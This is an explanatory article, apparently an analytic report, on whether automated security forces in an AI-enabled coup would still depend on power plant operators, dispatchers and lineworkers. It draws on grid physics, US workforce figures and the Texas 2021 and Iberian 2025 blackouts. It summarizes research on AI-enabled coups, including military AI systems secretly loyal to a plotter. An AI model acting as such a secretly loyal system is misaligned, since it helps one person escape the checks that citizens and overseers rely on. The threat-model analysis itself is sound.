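# Power grid and generation workers as a dependency of automated security forces

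## Why would an automated security force still depend on energy workers?

An automated security force consists of the robots, drones, cameras, communications networks and data centers that let a government police its population, or fight, using few people. All of this equipment needs electricity, and people still run the power plants, operate the grid and repair the lines. A government that replaced its soldiers and police officers with machines would need fewer people to carry weapons but would depend more on the power system.

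The term "energy workers" covers four occupations. Plant operators and technicians run the power stations. System operators, also called dispatchers, balance supply and demand from control rooms and direct the switching of lines. Lineworkers build and repair power lines. Substation crews look after the sites where equipment changes the voltage and connects lines.

### The argument that AI could free rulers from other people

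*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, starts from the old observation that even dictators cannot rule alone. They need soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the administration, and a broad workforce to produce what the state lives on. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can attempt. The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit because a ruler could replace these people with systems loyal to him alone. It adds that strikes and civil disobedience after a coup might fail because the new ruler could replace the strikers with AI workers.

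In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how officers in Ghana took power, but discontent spread through the rest of society and they ended up handing the country back to a more democratic government. The officers had the guns, but they needed everyone else to "play ball" for the country to function. Davidson says that powerful enough AI may make it possible to replace those people too.

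The paper's argument explicitly assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and that can also do physical work through robots able to replace soldiers and manual laborers. The paper describes this as far beyond the AI of April 2025, when it was written. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot's running cost, then about $18 an hour, could fall below $1 once factories build such robots at scale. If all of this holds, energy workers are no obstacle, because a ruler who can replace soldiers with robots can also replace the crews that maintain power lines.

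On Davidson and colleagues' account, machines could enforce a ruler's orders while people still do most other physical work, including running power plants and the grid. They expect automation to arrive gradually, and they name militaries among the places where competition will push it hardest. They also don't think a coup needs a fully automated army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

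A ruler can make do with a passive army but needs energy workers to turn up. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed with 10 percent of military AI systems secretly loyal to him, provided the other 90 percent default to inaction. Soldiers can likewise stay in barracks during a coup, which needs only that nobody stops it, but if lineworkers stay at home, broken power lines don't get repaired.

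The importance of this dependence depends on how long the gap lasts between automating security forces and automating energy work. Davidson and colleagues think that once AI can automate its own research, many of the relevant capabilities might appear at around the same time, which could make the gap short. But a robot that can do a job in a demonstration still has to be built in large numbers and put to work across a whole country's grid. The length of the dependence is determined more by how power systems work than by how coups work, and could plausibly be anywhere from a few years to several decades.

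### From the power plant to the charging dock

A police drone that recharges in a dock on a city roof, for example, uses electricity from a power plant. There, steam, gas, wind or falling water turns a turbine that drives a generator, or solar panels produce the electricity directly. A transformer beside the plant then raises the voltage to reduce the energy that the wires lose as heat. For a given amount of power, doubling the voltage halves the current, and because the loss grows with the square of the current, it falls to a quarter.

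High-voltage transmission lines carry the power across the country to a substation. According to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, substations hold transformers that raise or lower the voltage, along with switching, protection and control equipment. A medium-voltage line called a feeder then carries the power to a neighborhood or a group of sites. Near the building, a small transformer lowers the voltage to wall-socket level, and the dock's charger recharges the drone's battery.

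The drone's dock is only one part of the force that needs power. The street cameras and the radio mast that carries the drone's video may be on the same feeder as the dock or on a different one, and a powered dock is of limited use if the mast has no power. The data center that analyzes the video may be far away, and a large one often has its own substation.

Transmission networks usually have several paths between two points. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, this redundancy helps prevent the failure of a single line or plant from interrupting service. Many distribution feeders have only one path, so a tree across the line cuts off everything beyond the break until a crew arrives or someone can switch part of the load to a neighboring line.

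### Why supply must match demand at every moment

Power lines store almost no electricity, so apart from what batteries and reservoirs hold, plants have to generate it at the moment customers use it. Grid frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, shows whether they are keeping up. It is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, explain that all the conventional generators on one grid spin in lockstep. When customers draw more power than the plants put in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they all slow down together and the frequency falls.

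This stored energy of motion, called inertia, buys a few seconds. A short formula gives the initial speed of the fall:

rate of fall = normal frequency × power shortfall ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

Denholm and colleagues give the example of a grid on which one of 30 identical 1,000-megawatt plants fails. Suppose the rotating parts of each remaining plant store enough energy to supply its full output for four seconds, an ordinary value for a large machine. Together the 29 plants store 116,000 megawatt-seconds, and the frequency drops by 60 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 116,000), or about 0.26 Hz each second. If nothing else responded, it would fall from 60 Hz to 59.5 Hz in about two seconds.

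In most of the United States, automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers when the grid's frequency falls to 59.5 Hz, less than 1 percent below normal (the threshold in Texas is 59.3 Hz). This is called load shedding, and it is meant to keep the rest of the grid running. Before the frequency falls that far, governors at the power plants should sense the slowing and open valves to let in more steam. Both responses happen without human involvement. Over the following minutes, operators bring in reserves, some within ten minutes and others within half an hour, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works*.

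If these defenses fall short, many generators disconnect because low frequency can damage them. That removes more supply, so the frequency drops further and more generators disconnect. The result is a grid collapse, the loss of supply across all or a large part of a grid. In February 2021, extreme cold knocked out power plants in Texas and brought the grid close enough to collapse that its operator had utilities cut customers off in rotation over three days. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, utilities typically spare hospitals and water treatment plants during load shedding. A government could also protect police docks and data centers, which would help during rationing but not after a collapse, when there is no supply left to ration.

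Excess voltage can collapse a grid, as well as a shortage of power. On April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power after voltage, the electrical pressure on the lines, rose too high. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, gives the sequence in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Generators in Granada supplying 355 megawatts disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 more a second later, and by 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Those three generation losses total about 2,000 megawatts, compared with a Spanish load of 25,638 megawatts reported by the trade publication Digital Substation. Automatic load shedding started, but it is designed for shortages and could not stop an overvoltage. Spanish operators still had equipment available that would have lowered the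 voltage, but they had to switch it manually and did not have time.

The collapse took under half a minute, leaving operators almost no chance to intervene, and the restart took them most of a day. Most power plants need outside electricity to start their pumps and controls, so operators have to restart a dead grid from the few that do not, mainly hydroelectric and diesel units. Engineers call this a black start. Portugal had two such plants. According to ENTSO-E (2025), both failed at first and then succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, and operators gradually expanded a small live network around each. They finished restoring the Portuguese transmission grid at 00:22 and the Spanish one at about 04:00.

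### What energy workers do

System operators spend an ordinary day making small corrections to a plan. At PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, staff schedule generators the day before, and dispatchers and reliability engineers check the schedule against expected demand, adding plants where it falls short. During the day, software does much of the fine adjustment. Teaching slides from PSERC, a university research consortium on power systems, describe a signal sent every four seconds to raise or lower the output of selected plants. The operators watch for problems the plan didn't anticipate, such as an overheating line or a plant that has gone offline. From the control room, they monitor and switch distant equipment through a computer system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

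In an emergency, grid operators' decisions become harder and more political. The U.S. Department of Energy describes a sequence of measures. Operators first warn the power companies and suspend non-essential work, including routine maintenance, so that every plant and line is available. They then use all remaining supply, including imports, and after that have large industrial customers switch off, as those customers have agreed to do by contract. Last, they tell each utility how much load to cut. Someone has to decide which districts lose power, either at that point or in advance.

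Plant staff monitor temperatures and pressures to keep machines within their limits, take in fuel, and fix pumps and valves before a small fault forces a shutdown. Restarting a large plant can take hours, days or even weeks, according to the engineering education site Practical Engineering. A black start, which restores the grid after a total blackout, depends most on the crews at a few hydroelectric and diesel plants.

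Lineworkers and substation crews do the grid's field work. They inspect poles, replace worn parts, and test the breakers and relays that isolate faults. After a storm, they find the damage, make it safe and rebuild. When SCADA or its communication links fail, the control room depends on them to drive to the substation and operate the switches there. In the United States, these crews work for many different employers. National Grid's *Where does electricity come from?* counts around 3,000 electric distribution providers, so no single order or walkout would reach all of them.

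### Control, repair, and maintenance and fuel

An automated security force depends on energy workers in three ways, which differ in how soon the workers' absence would harm the force.

Machines already handle the grid control tasks that must be done within seconds, but an automated security force would still depend on people for most of the control work in the hours that follow. Operators rearrange supply after a failure, choose whom to cut off and restart the grid after a total blackout. Leaving the control room empty on a mild day might cause no trouble for some time, but it would be far more dangerous during a heat wave or just after a large plant has failed.

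An automated force's dependence on repair crews builds over days and weeks. Storms, trees, animals and cars routinely break distribution equipment, even without sabotage. If crews stop coming, the grid as a whole may keep running, but local outages will accumulate and eventually cut power to some of the docks, cameras and radio masts the force uses.

Dependence on workers for maintenance and reactor refueling takes months or years to show, as plants come due for overhauls, trees grow near power lines, transformers age, and reactors use up their fuel. Other fuel shortages can show sooner. A coal plant can run for weeks on the coal in its yard, while a gas plant that loses its pipeline supply may stop almost at once. Operators can also suspend maintenance to keep the grid under control through an afternoon of short supply, but this makes a later breakdown more likely.

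Seizing a capital may take a weekend, and charged batteries and a few diesel generators could be enough for that long. Davidson and colleagues also warn that coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, and a ruler who means to do that needs electricity through every storm season and every overhaul. The dependence on energy workers is therefore probably a weak safeguard against the coup itself, and any constraint it imposes would fall on the regime that follows.

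Such a regime could try to leave the public grid altogether by islanding, which means separating a site or an area from the grid and supplying it from its own generation. A microgrid is a local network designed to run either connected to the grid or islanded. A police headquarters with solar panels, batteries and a diesel generator could keep running through a national grid collapse without the dispatcher in the regional control room. It would still need people to deliver diesel, replace failed batteries and repair the generator. Software or the site's own staff would also have to take over the dispatcher's job of matching supply to demand, with far fewer plants to fall back on.

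## How many people keep the electricity on?

In the United States, about 190,000 people run the power plants, balance the grid, and repair its lines and substations. Including everyone else employed by private power plants, such as engineers, mechanics and office staff, the total is a little over 300,000. The US military has about 1.3 million people on active duty, so an automated security force could replace far more soldiers than the number of energy workers it would still need.

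### Counting by occupation

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, counts 43,700 jobs in these occupations in 2025. Of these workers, 29,800 operate non-nuclear power plants, 5,200 control nuclear reactors, and 8,600 are system operators, whom the bureau calls power distributors and dispatchers.

Lineworkers are a much larger group. They held 127,400 jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*. Utilities employed 48 percent of them, construction firms and specialty contractors 36 percent, and local governments 10 percent. If the government took over every utility, more than a third of the country's lineworkers would therefore not automatically become its employees. In China, the state already owns the two companies that run most of the grid, State Grid and China Southern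 Power Grid.

Substation crews are harder to count. The closest official category covers people who repair electrical equipment in power plants and substations. The careers site Wagedex repackages the bureau's data in its *Career Outlook*, which lists 20,720 such workers in 2023. Together, the three counts come to about 192,000, although they refer to different years. The Wagedex figure is second-hand, but even a large error in it would barely change the total.

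These occupations leave out many people who work at power plants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts jobs by industry, and private companies that generate electricity had 161,100 employees in December 2025, including their plant operators. Replacing the operators in the first total with all of these employees gives about 318,000. This is only a rough upper figure, because it counts some repairers twice and omits many employees of publicly owned plants.

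Payroll employment in power generation fell from 197,500 in January 2000 to 140,700 at the end of 2020, then recovered by about 20,000. Fossil-fuel plants have lost more than a third of their jobs since 2000, and nearly all the recent growth has come from other kinds of generation, particularly solar and wind.

### Why the Department of Energy counts more than two million

The Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) gives much larger totals, with 1,492,000 workers in energy transmission, distribution and storage in 2025. The report's figure for electricity generation is 919,000, according to *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* on the Pennsylvania news site MyChesCo.

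Most of the gap comes from whom the department counts. Its survey covers employees who spend "some portion of their time" on the energy side of a business. Utilities employ only 457,000 of the 1,492,000 workers in transmission, distribution and storage, fewer than the 555,000 in construction. About 235,000 work in wholesale and transport, 143,000 in business services and 88,000 in factories. The category also extends well beyond electricity to include people who distribute natural gas and about 123,000 who move fuels and other energy goods by truck, rail, air or water.

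Utility generation accounts for 192,000 jobs in the Department of Energy report, fairly close to the bureau's 161,100. Another 294,000 people build and install new generating equipment, and 201,000 work in services such as engineering, law and software.

For a walkout that lasts days or weeks, the count by occupation is a better guide than the count by industry. Customers may lose power if dispatchers or lineworkers stay home, whereas the absence of a crew building a solar farm delays the farm's opening. The count by industry mixes these two kinds of workers because it puts lineworkers employed by contractors under construction, along with the people who lay new pipelines.

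Over several years, more of the wider group would matter. The grid needs factories to make replacement transformers and construction firms to build new lines, so a government that relied on automated security forces for decades would need both. It could probably manage without most of the lawyers and software consultants for a long time.

### How many people one desk needs

A control room never closes, so someone has to sit at each desk for all 168 hours of the week. If each person works 40 hours, each desk needs 4.2 people, plus cover for vacations, illness and training.

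The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Utilities* gives an average of 11 vacation days after one year of service in the industry and 22 after twenty years. Suppose a typical operator gets 16.5, halfway between the two, and spends another ten working days on holidays and sick leave and ten on training. The last two numbers are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. At eight hours a day, the absences add up to 292 hours a year, which gives:

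people per desk = hours in a year ÷ hours each person spends at the desk

people per desk = 8,760 ÷ (2,080 − 292) ≈ 4.9

So one desk needs about five people, and the details don't change that number much. Utility employees averaged 42.7 paid hours a week in April 2026, and using that instead of 40 lowers the number to about 4.5. If operators spend one week in six on training, it rises to nearly six. Switching between 8-hour and 12-hour shifts, both of which are common, doesn't change the number as long as weekly hours stay the same.

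The same ratio gives a rough estimate of how many people are at work at any time. If all 43,700 plant operators and dispatchers in the United States worked in round-the-clock rotations, about 8,700 would be on shift at once, including about 1,700 system operators. A walkout would therefore not have to involve the whole workforce to cause trouble on its first night, but employers would turn first to off-duty staff to fill the gap.

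In an emergency, two people can cover a desk by alternating 12-hour shifts. Each then works 84 hours a week with no days off, and if one gets sick, the desk is empty for half the day. That might be tolerable for a week or two, but it is a poor way to run a grid for a whole summer.

### How many people work at each kind of plant

Power plants differ widely in how many people they employ. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for private employers. The nuclear job count is an estimate made by subtracting the other categories from the bureau's total for all non-fossil generation.

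| Kind of generation | Private jobs, December 2025 | Jobs per establishment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | about 37,500 | 192.0 |
| Fossil fuel | 74,900 | 39.4 |
| Wind | 15,000 | 16.8 |
| Hydropower | 8,000 | 12.2 |
| Solar | 16,900 | 6.3 |

An establishment is a single workplace, which can be an office as well as a power plant, so the table's ratios are easy to misread as staff per plant. The 37,500 nuclear jobs, at 192 per establishment, are spread over nearly 200 establishments, but the United States has only about 55 operating nuclear power plants. Dividing the jobs among those plants gives roughly 700 people per plant. Some of those people work in company offices, but the table's ratio probably still understates the staff of a nuclear plant by a wide margin.

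At the other end of the table, the average solar workplace has barely enough employees to staff one desk around the clock, even if all of them worked shifts. Solar companies usually manage with so few people on site by monitoring many sites from one remote control center and sending technicians out when something breaks. The remote staff may be counted under another establishment, or under a different industry if they work for a service company.

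The table also leaves out contractors, whom plants bring in for major overhauls. A nuclear plant can take on hundreds of temporary workers when it shuts down to refuel. The table omits public employees too. This matters most for hydropower, because federal agencies own many of the largest US dams, including Hoover and Grand Coulee. Government bodies employ 16 percent of all plant operators and dispatchers.

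The ratios also don't account for output. A large reactor can generate as much electricity in a year as dozens of ordinary solar farms, so a nuclear plant's bigger staff doesn't necessarily mean more labor per unit of electricity. The ratios do give some idea of where people work. The number of coal plants run by US electric utilities fell by 49 percent between 2014 and 2024. As solar and wind farms replace these plants, fewer energy workers work at a large plant, and more drive between small sites or monitor them remotely.

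### New York's control rooms in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, grid operators had to work out the smallest staff that could run a control room. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) balances supply and demand for a state of nearly 20 million people with seven operators on each shift. By the arithmetic above, filling those seven positions on every shift takes about 35 people. An outbreak among them could have left the control room short of qualified staff within days.

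On March 23, 2020, NYISO's operators began living at work. Bloomberg's *New York Grid Operators Now Living Onsite to Keep Power Flowing* (2020) describes four teams of volunteers who moved into trailers at two control centers near Albany. A week later, according to POWER's *NYISO Workers Now Living at Grid Control Centers*, 37 people were living on site: 33 operators and managers, two people who looked after the buildings, and two who provided the food.

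The day shift worked at one center and the night shift at the other, to make infection less likely to spread between them. NYISO tested the operators before they entered and took their temperatures twice a day, and a maintenance worker sterilized the control room between shifts. The operators worked 12-hour shifts, according to E&E News. Four teams sharing the week equally would each average 42 hours, close to an ordinary working week. NYISO therefore had some room to cut further, to two teams of seven working every day, at least for a short time.

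The arrangement lasted for weeks. In *Falling COVID-19 cases may signal beginning of the end for NYISO sequestation*, S&P Global (2020) reported on May 6 that the crews were still living on site. Northey and Iaconangelo (2020) reported that NYISO thought the crews could stay indefinitely. If infections had closed both control rooms at once, the utilities Consolidated Edison and National Grid would have helped run the grid.

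PJM, the grid operator farther south, prepared for an even worse shortage. Its *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus* suggests setting up a separate "dirty" control room where dispatchers who had tested positive but had no symptoms could keep working. This was a last resort for maintaining minimum staffing, but PJM's planners apparently still preferred it to using unqualified dispatchers or leaving positions empty.

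These measures show that a few dozen qualified people, with meals and somewhere to sleep, can keep a large grid in balance for over a month, but balancing the grid is only part of keeping the electricity on. NYISO's operators direct power plants and transmission across the state, while local utilities have their own control rooms. National Grid, which supplies parts of New York and New England, had 200 control-center employees living at work for 30 days at a time, according to WBUF's *National Grid Buffalo Employees Are Living at Work During COVID-19 Pandemic*. The grid also needs plant staff and line crews, who can't do their jobs while confined to a control-room site.

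The season probably helped as well. With offices and shops closed, New York's peak demand that spring was only about 15,000 megawatts, according to NYISO. This lightened the work in some respects, but low demand can push voltage too high, and operators had to focus more on keeping it within limits. A summer heat wave or a series of storms would have been harder for the same crews to handle.

New York's operators also wanted the arrangement to work. A government facing a strike could house loyal operators on site in the same way, out of reach of pickets and pressure from neighbors. It would first have to find enough qualified people willing to go in, and they would still depend on plant operators and lineworkers off site.

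### Training and replacement

Plant operators and dispatchers typically need several years of training and experience on the job to become fully competent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Lineworkers take three or four years to reach the journey level, at which they can do most tasks without supervision. Most people in these jobs start with only a high school diploma, so a government could find recruits easily, but it would have to wait for them to learn the work.

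Some of this knowledge applies to only one place. US reactor operators have to pass a licensing exam set by the nuclear regulator, and the license is valid only at the plant they were examined for. In a walkout, a company that followed the rules would need new licenses for any reactor operators it brought in from other plants. An authoritarian government could waive the rule, but the replacements would still be learning unfamiliar controls on a running reactor.

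Experienced people also need time to learn a new control room. Jon Sawyer, who managed grid operations at NYISO, said in Greentech Media's *Coronavirus Pushes New York's Grid Operators to Work and Live in Isolation* that training on the software alone takes months. Its displays show tens of thousands of measurements from across the state, updated every six seconds. Many of New York's operators had run reactors on nuclear submarines or worked in air traffic control, so military experience can be a good start, but they still had to train for the grid.

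Ordinary turnover would shrink the workforce even without a strike if no one replaced the people who left. The bureau expects about 3,400 openings a year for plant operators and dispatchers, nearly 8 percent of those jobs, all to replace people who retire or leave for other work. The rate for lineworkers is about the same, excluding openings from growth. If training stopped and people kept leaving at this rate, about a third of the workforce would be gone in five years. A government could slow the loss by banning resignations, but it can't put off retirement and ill health forever.

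These skills already appear to be scarce in the United States. The median plant operator or dispatcher earned $105,080 in 2025, about twice the median for all US workers, and the median lineworker earned $92,560 in 2024. Danger, night shifts and union contracts explain some of that pay, but unemployment in the utility industry was 2.4 percent in April 2026, so few trained people were looking for work. Electricity transmission and distribution added 17,900 jobs in 2025 on the Department of Energy's broad count, growth that MyChesCo links partly to rising demand from data centers. A government building data centers for an automated security force would add to that demand, and could end up competing for the lineworkers it needs to maintain the existing grid.

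## How much of grid control and plant operation is automated?

Machines handle the split-second responses and much of the routine balancing over the following minutes. People mainly step in when the automatic responses run out or when crews need a line made safe. Power plants vary more in how much they rely on people. Many solar farms and hydroelectric stations need nobody on site on an ordinary day, but a US nuclear plant needs licensed operators around the clock.

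### The first minute

The fastest control equipment on a grid is the protective relay, which measures current and voltage to detect faults, such as the surge of current when a tree touches a line. When a relay detects a fault, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, as NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) explains. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets the continent's reliability standards.) On high-voltage lines this usually takes about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to intervene, so engineers decide in advance how the relay will respond by choosing its settings.

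Many faults, such as a brief arc across an insulator caused by lightning, disappear once the current stops. Relays therefore often switch the line back on after a short pause, which engineers call autoreclosing. If the fault is still there, the breaker opens again, and after a set number of attempts it stays open until a dispatcher decides what to do. *Understanding the Impact of Autoreclosing on Voltage Ride-Through of Large Electronic Loads* (Zechevikj and Santoso, 2026) explains that autoreclosing can make AI data centers switch to their backup supply within a few cycles, or a few sixtieths of a second.

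A relay may also fail to trip, trip too late, or disconnect equipment that has no fault. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that works under NERC, treats all of these as misoperations and warns that they tend to make transmission outages worse. After a misoperation, protection engineers have to work out what went wrong and change the settings.

The governors at the power plants respond next, without a signal from the control room. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) places most of this response between 10 and 60 seconds after a disturbance. With a common setting, a governor would take a generator from zero to full output if the frequency fell by 5 percent, which is 3 Hz on a 60-Hz grid. For a smaller fall:

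extra output = generator's capacity × fall in frequency ÷ 3 Hz

A 500-megawatt generator would add 25 megawatts if the frequency fell by 0.15 Hz. If it was already producing 475 megawatts, that would use up its spare capacity, and the governor could not respond to a further fall. Governors also only stop the fall, so something else has to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz.

### From seconds to minutes

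Automatic generation control (AGC), the software that adjusts selected plants during the day, does this over roughly one to ten minutes. It relies on measurements that SCADA typically collects every two to six seconds. Most control areas trade power with their neighbors, so the software also has to work out how much of an imbalance each area should correct. It calculates a number called the area control error:

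area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10 × bias × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Bias is how much an area is expected to help correct the frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, and engineers write it as a negative number. NERC gives the example of an area that has bought 300 megawatts but is taking 310 while the frequency is 60.01 Hz. Imports count as negative exports and the area's bias is −50, so the error is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 megawatts. The area is 5 megawatts short because it is taking 10 megawatts more than it bought, and only 5 of those count as help in lowering the slightly high frequency.

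Automatic generation control (AGC) can adjust only plants that are already running and can still raise or lower their output. Dispatchers make further adjustments by hand, start more plants, and restore the reserves after a failure.

Other software checks whether the lines can carry the power. A state estimator takes the voltages, currents and breaker positions from SCADA and calculates the values that nobody measures directly. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of a line, transformer or generator, one at a time, and lists what would overload. MISO and SPP, which run the grids in much of the central United States, repeat this analysis every two to six minutes, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry into that winter's blackouts. (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.)

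Operators choose what to do about the problems on the list. If the next failure could set off a cascade of outages, they have at most 30 minutes to remove the danger. They may change which plants run, cut power sales that cross an overloaded line, or ask its owner whether the line can safely carry more for a while.

Market dispatch software runs every five minutes. It finds the cheapest combination of generators that meets expected demand, keeps enough in reserve and stays within the limits of the transmission lines. Operators add limits when they expect problems, though on a quiet day they may have little to change. If no combination of plants can meet demand, some customers have to go without power.

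### Texas on February 15, 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid, which can import at most 1,220 megawatts from its neighbors. On the evening of February 14, demand set a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. From about 10 p.m., generators began failing, mostly because equipment froze, and the grid lost about 6,000 megawatts of supply in three hours.

Under ERCOT's procedures, each emergency step depended mainly on its remaining reserves, the power plants and customers that could respond quickly to a falling frequency. At 12:15 a.m., with less than 2,300 megawatts in reserve, ERCOT declared the first level of emergency and called on customers who had agreed to cut their use. At 1:20, after reserves fell below 1,430 megawatts, it ordered utilities to start disconnecting other customers. By then the running generators had so little room to increase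 their output that losing one producing only 133 megawatts lowered the frequency by about 0.03 Hz.

ERCOT gave five orders in 40 minutes, as the inquiry's chronology records:

| Time | New cut ordered (MW) | Total ordered (MW) | Frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.944 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 1,000 | 2,000 | 59.820 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 3,000 | 5,000 | 59.496 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 3,500 | 8,500 | 59.306 |
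| 2:00 a.m. | 2,000 | 10,500 | rising (59.689 at 1:57) |

The first order brought the frequency back to 60 Hz by 1:26, but generators kept failing. Five failures between 1:44 and 1:49 removed another 1,712 megawatts. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a timer on the relays that protect generators from running too slowly. If the frequency had stayed that low for nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, possibly blacking out the entire grid. It climbed back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

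Automatic load shedding had cut only about 276 megawatts, when a few relays tripped slightly early. The relays were set to disconnect the first block of customers, 5 percent of demand, at 59.3 Hz, but the lowest recorded frequency was 59.304 Hz. For those four minutes the frequency was low enough to threaten the generators but too high to trigger the automatic cuts, so operators had to make any large cut themselves.

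The grid might still have survived if nobody had ordered any cuts. The frequency would probably have fallen through 59.3 Hz within minutes, and the relays would have cut about 3,000 megawatts at once. That might have stopped the fall, or it might have pushed the voltage or frequency too high and tripped more generators. FERC and NERC concluded that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

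Software could also have given ERCOT's orders. The operators were largely following written thresholds, and a program with control of the utilities' breakers could have followed them faster. ERCOT didn't have that control, so it told the utilities how much to cut, and they did so under their own plans. When the frequency rose past 60 Hz at 2:02 a.m., the last 5,500 megawatts of cuts were still taking effect, and by 2:30 ERCOT had told utilities to reconnect 1,500 megawatts.

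The utilities' plans listed critical customers to spare from power cuts, but mistakenly left out most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed. Some of these sites lost power, which reduced the supply of gas to power plants and made the electricity shortage worse. Software working from the same lists would have made the same cuts.

Sharing out the cuts became harder as the day went on, and by about 7 p.m. ERCOT had ordered 20,000 megawatts of them. Utilities had to spare critical sites, including police stations, and hold back at least 25 percent of demand for automatic load shedding in case the frequency fell again. That left too few feeders to rotate the cuts properly. The government's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021) lists 1.39 million customers affected by load shedding in Harris County, which includes most of Houston. More than 4.5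 million people in Texas lost power during the storm, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died across the affected region. A government that added thousands of drone docks, radio masts and data centers to the protected list would leave even fewer feeders to rotate.

### Work that dispatchers still do by hand

Dispatchers prepare and issue switching orders to route power around equipment that needs maintenance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A switching order is a list of steps that must be done in sequence, because a step out of order can kill someone. For a line repair, the dispatcher typically opens the breakers at both ends. A field worker then opens and locks the disconnect switches, checks that the line is dead and connects it to the ground. The dispatcher lets the crew start only after that. Software can draft the list and check it against a model of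 the grid, but a person usually still has to go to the line to attach the grounds.

Black start is difficult because the live network is so small at first that each feeder operators reconnect disturbs it. Suppose a few hydroelectric generators with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts are running, and their rotating parts store enough energy to supply full output for four seconds. Connecting a feeder that draws 20 megawatts makes the frequency fall by 60 × 20 ÷ (2 × 800), or 0.75 Hz each second. That is nearly three times as fast as in Denholm and colleagues' example of a large grid losing a 1,000-megawatt plant. NERC advises that black-start units must be able to help control the frequency on their own, but operators still choose which feeder to connect next and estimate how much it will draw. The estimate is difficult because heaters, refrigerators and pumps that have been off for hours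 tend to start together.

Operators must also judge whether their data are right. A state estimator can flag a reading that doesn't fit the others if it has enough good readings to compare. In Texas, ERCOT learned after the emergency that some companies representing power plants hadn't updated their reserve figures promptly, so the numbers that guided its emergency steps may have been wrong. ERCOT's staff didn't catch this in time, which is some evidence that people aren't much better than software at spotting bad data. That afternoon, a staffed control center in Travis County, which includes Austin, completely lost the ability to monitor or control its equipment for at least half an hour, according to the *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report*.

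Some decisions involve several control rooms. At 4:17 a.m. on February 15, MISO's operators had grounds to cut the power flowing across their overloaded lines to SPP. They knew that SPP was also in trouble and that a cut would reduce supply to Texas. They waited while PJM took some wind farms offline to relieve the lines, and began cutting the flows at 7:30. Software could make this kind of trade-off if the neighboring grids agreed on the rules beforehand, but someone would have to anticipate the situation.

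### AI in the control room

Researchers have spent years trying to automate one of the harder control-room tasks, which is relieving overloaded lines by opening lines or rearranging the connections inside substations. This switching reroutes power, usually at much lower cost than changing which plants run. But each switch can affect distant parts of the grid, and *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) notes that the number of possible configurations grows rapidly with the size of the grid.

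From 2019 to 2023, researchers competed in a series called Learning to Run a Power Network to write programs that could keep a simulated grid running. Many entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. One of the 2019 entries did nothing until a line came close to its limit, and all later entries used some version of that rule. The winner of a 2022 competition was based on a method from AlphaZero, a game-playing program that simulates sequences of moves before choosing one. Programs that relied on hand-written rules and brute-force search also took several top-three places.

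Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, returned to the small grid from the 2019 competition, which has 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators. Each test could last 8,064 steps, or four weeks at the competition's usual five minutes per step. The scores show how much of that time each controller survived on average:

| Controller | Average survival |
|---|---|
| No action at all | 10.5% |
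| Reinforcement learning that changes plant output | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning that switches lines and substations | 40.3% |
| The same, trained on easier tasks first | 51.2% |
| Improved version with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search, rewarded only for survival | 98.4% |

Zetto and colleagues regard the last score as effectively solving this test, but it would be a poor record on a real grid. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3 percent of the four-week tests ended in failure, which is equivalent to one blackout every two and a half years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the controller, because the test grid is under far more strain than most real grids. Without any action, it failed after about three days on average.

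Size is probably the bigger obstacle. Even this small grid allows 405 switching actions, and real transmission networks have thousands of nodes. Some researchers use larger test grids, such as the 118-node one in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026). That paper compares its method with a controller adapted from a winning entry in 2023. The controller performs well but works only in that test environment. A real grid changes whenever a company builds a line or takes one out for repair, so a controller for it would have to handle layouts it hadn't seen in training.

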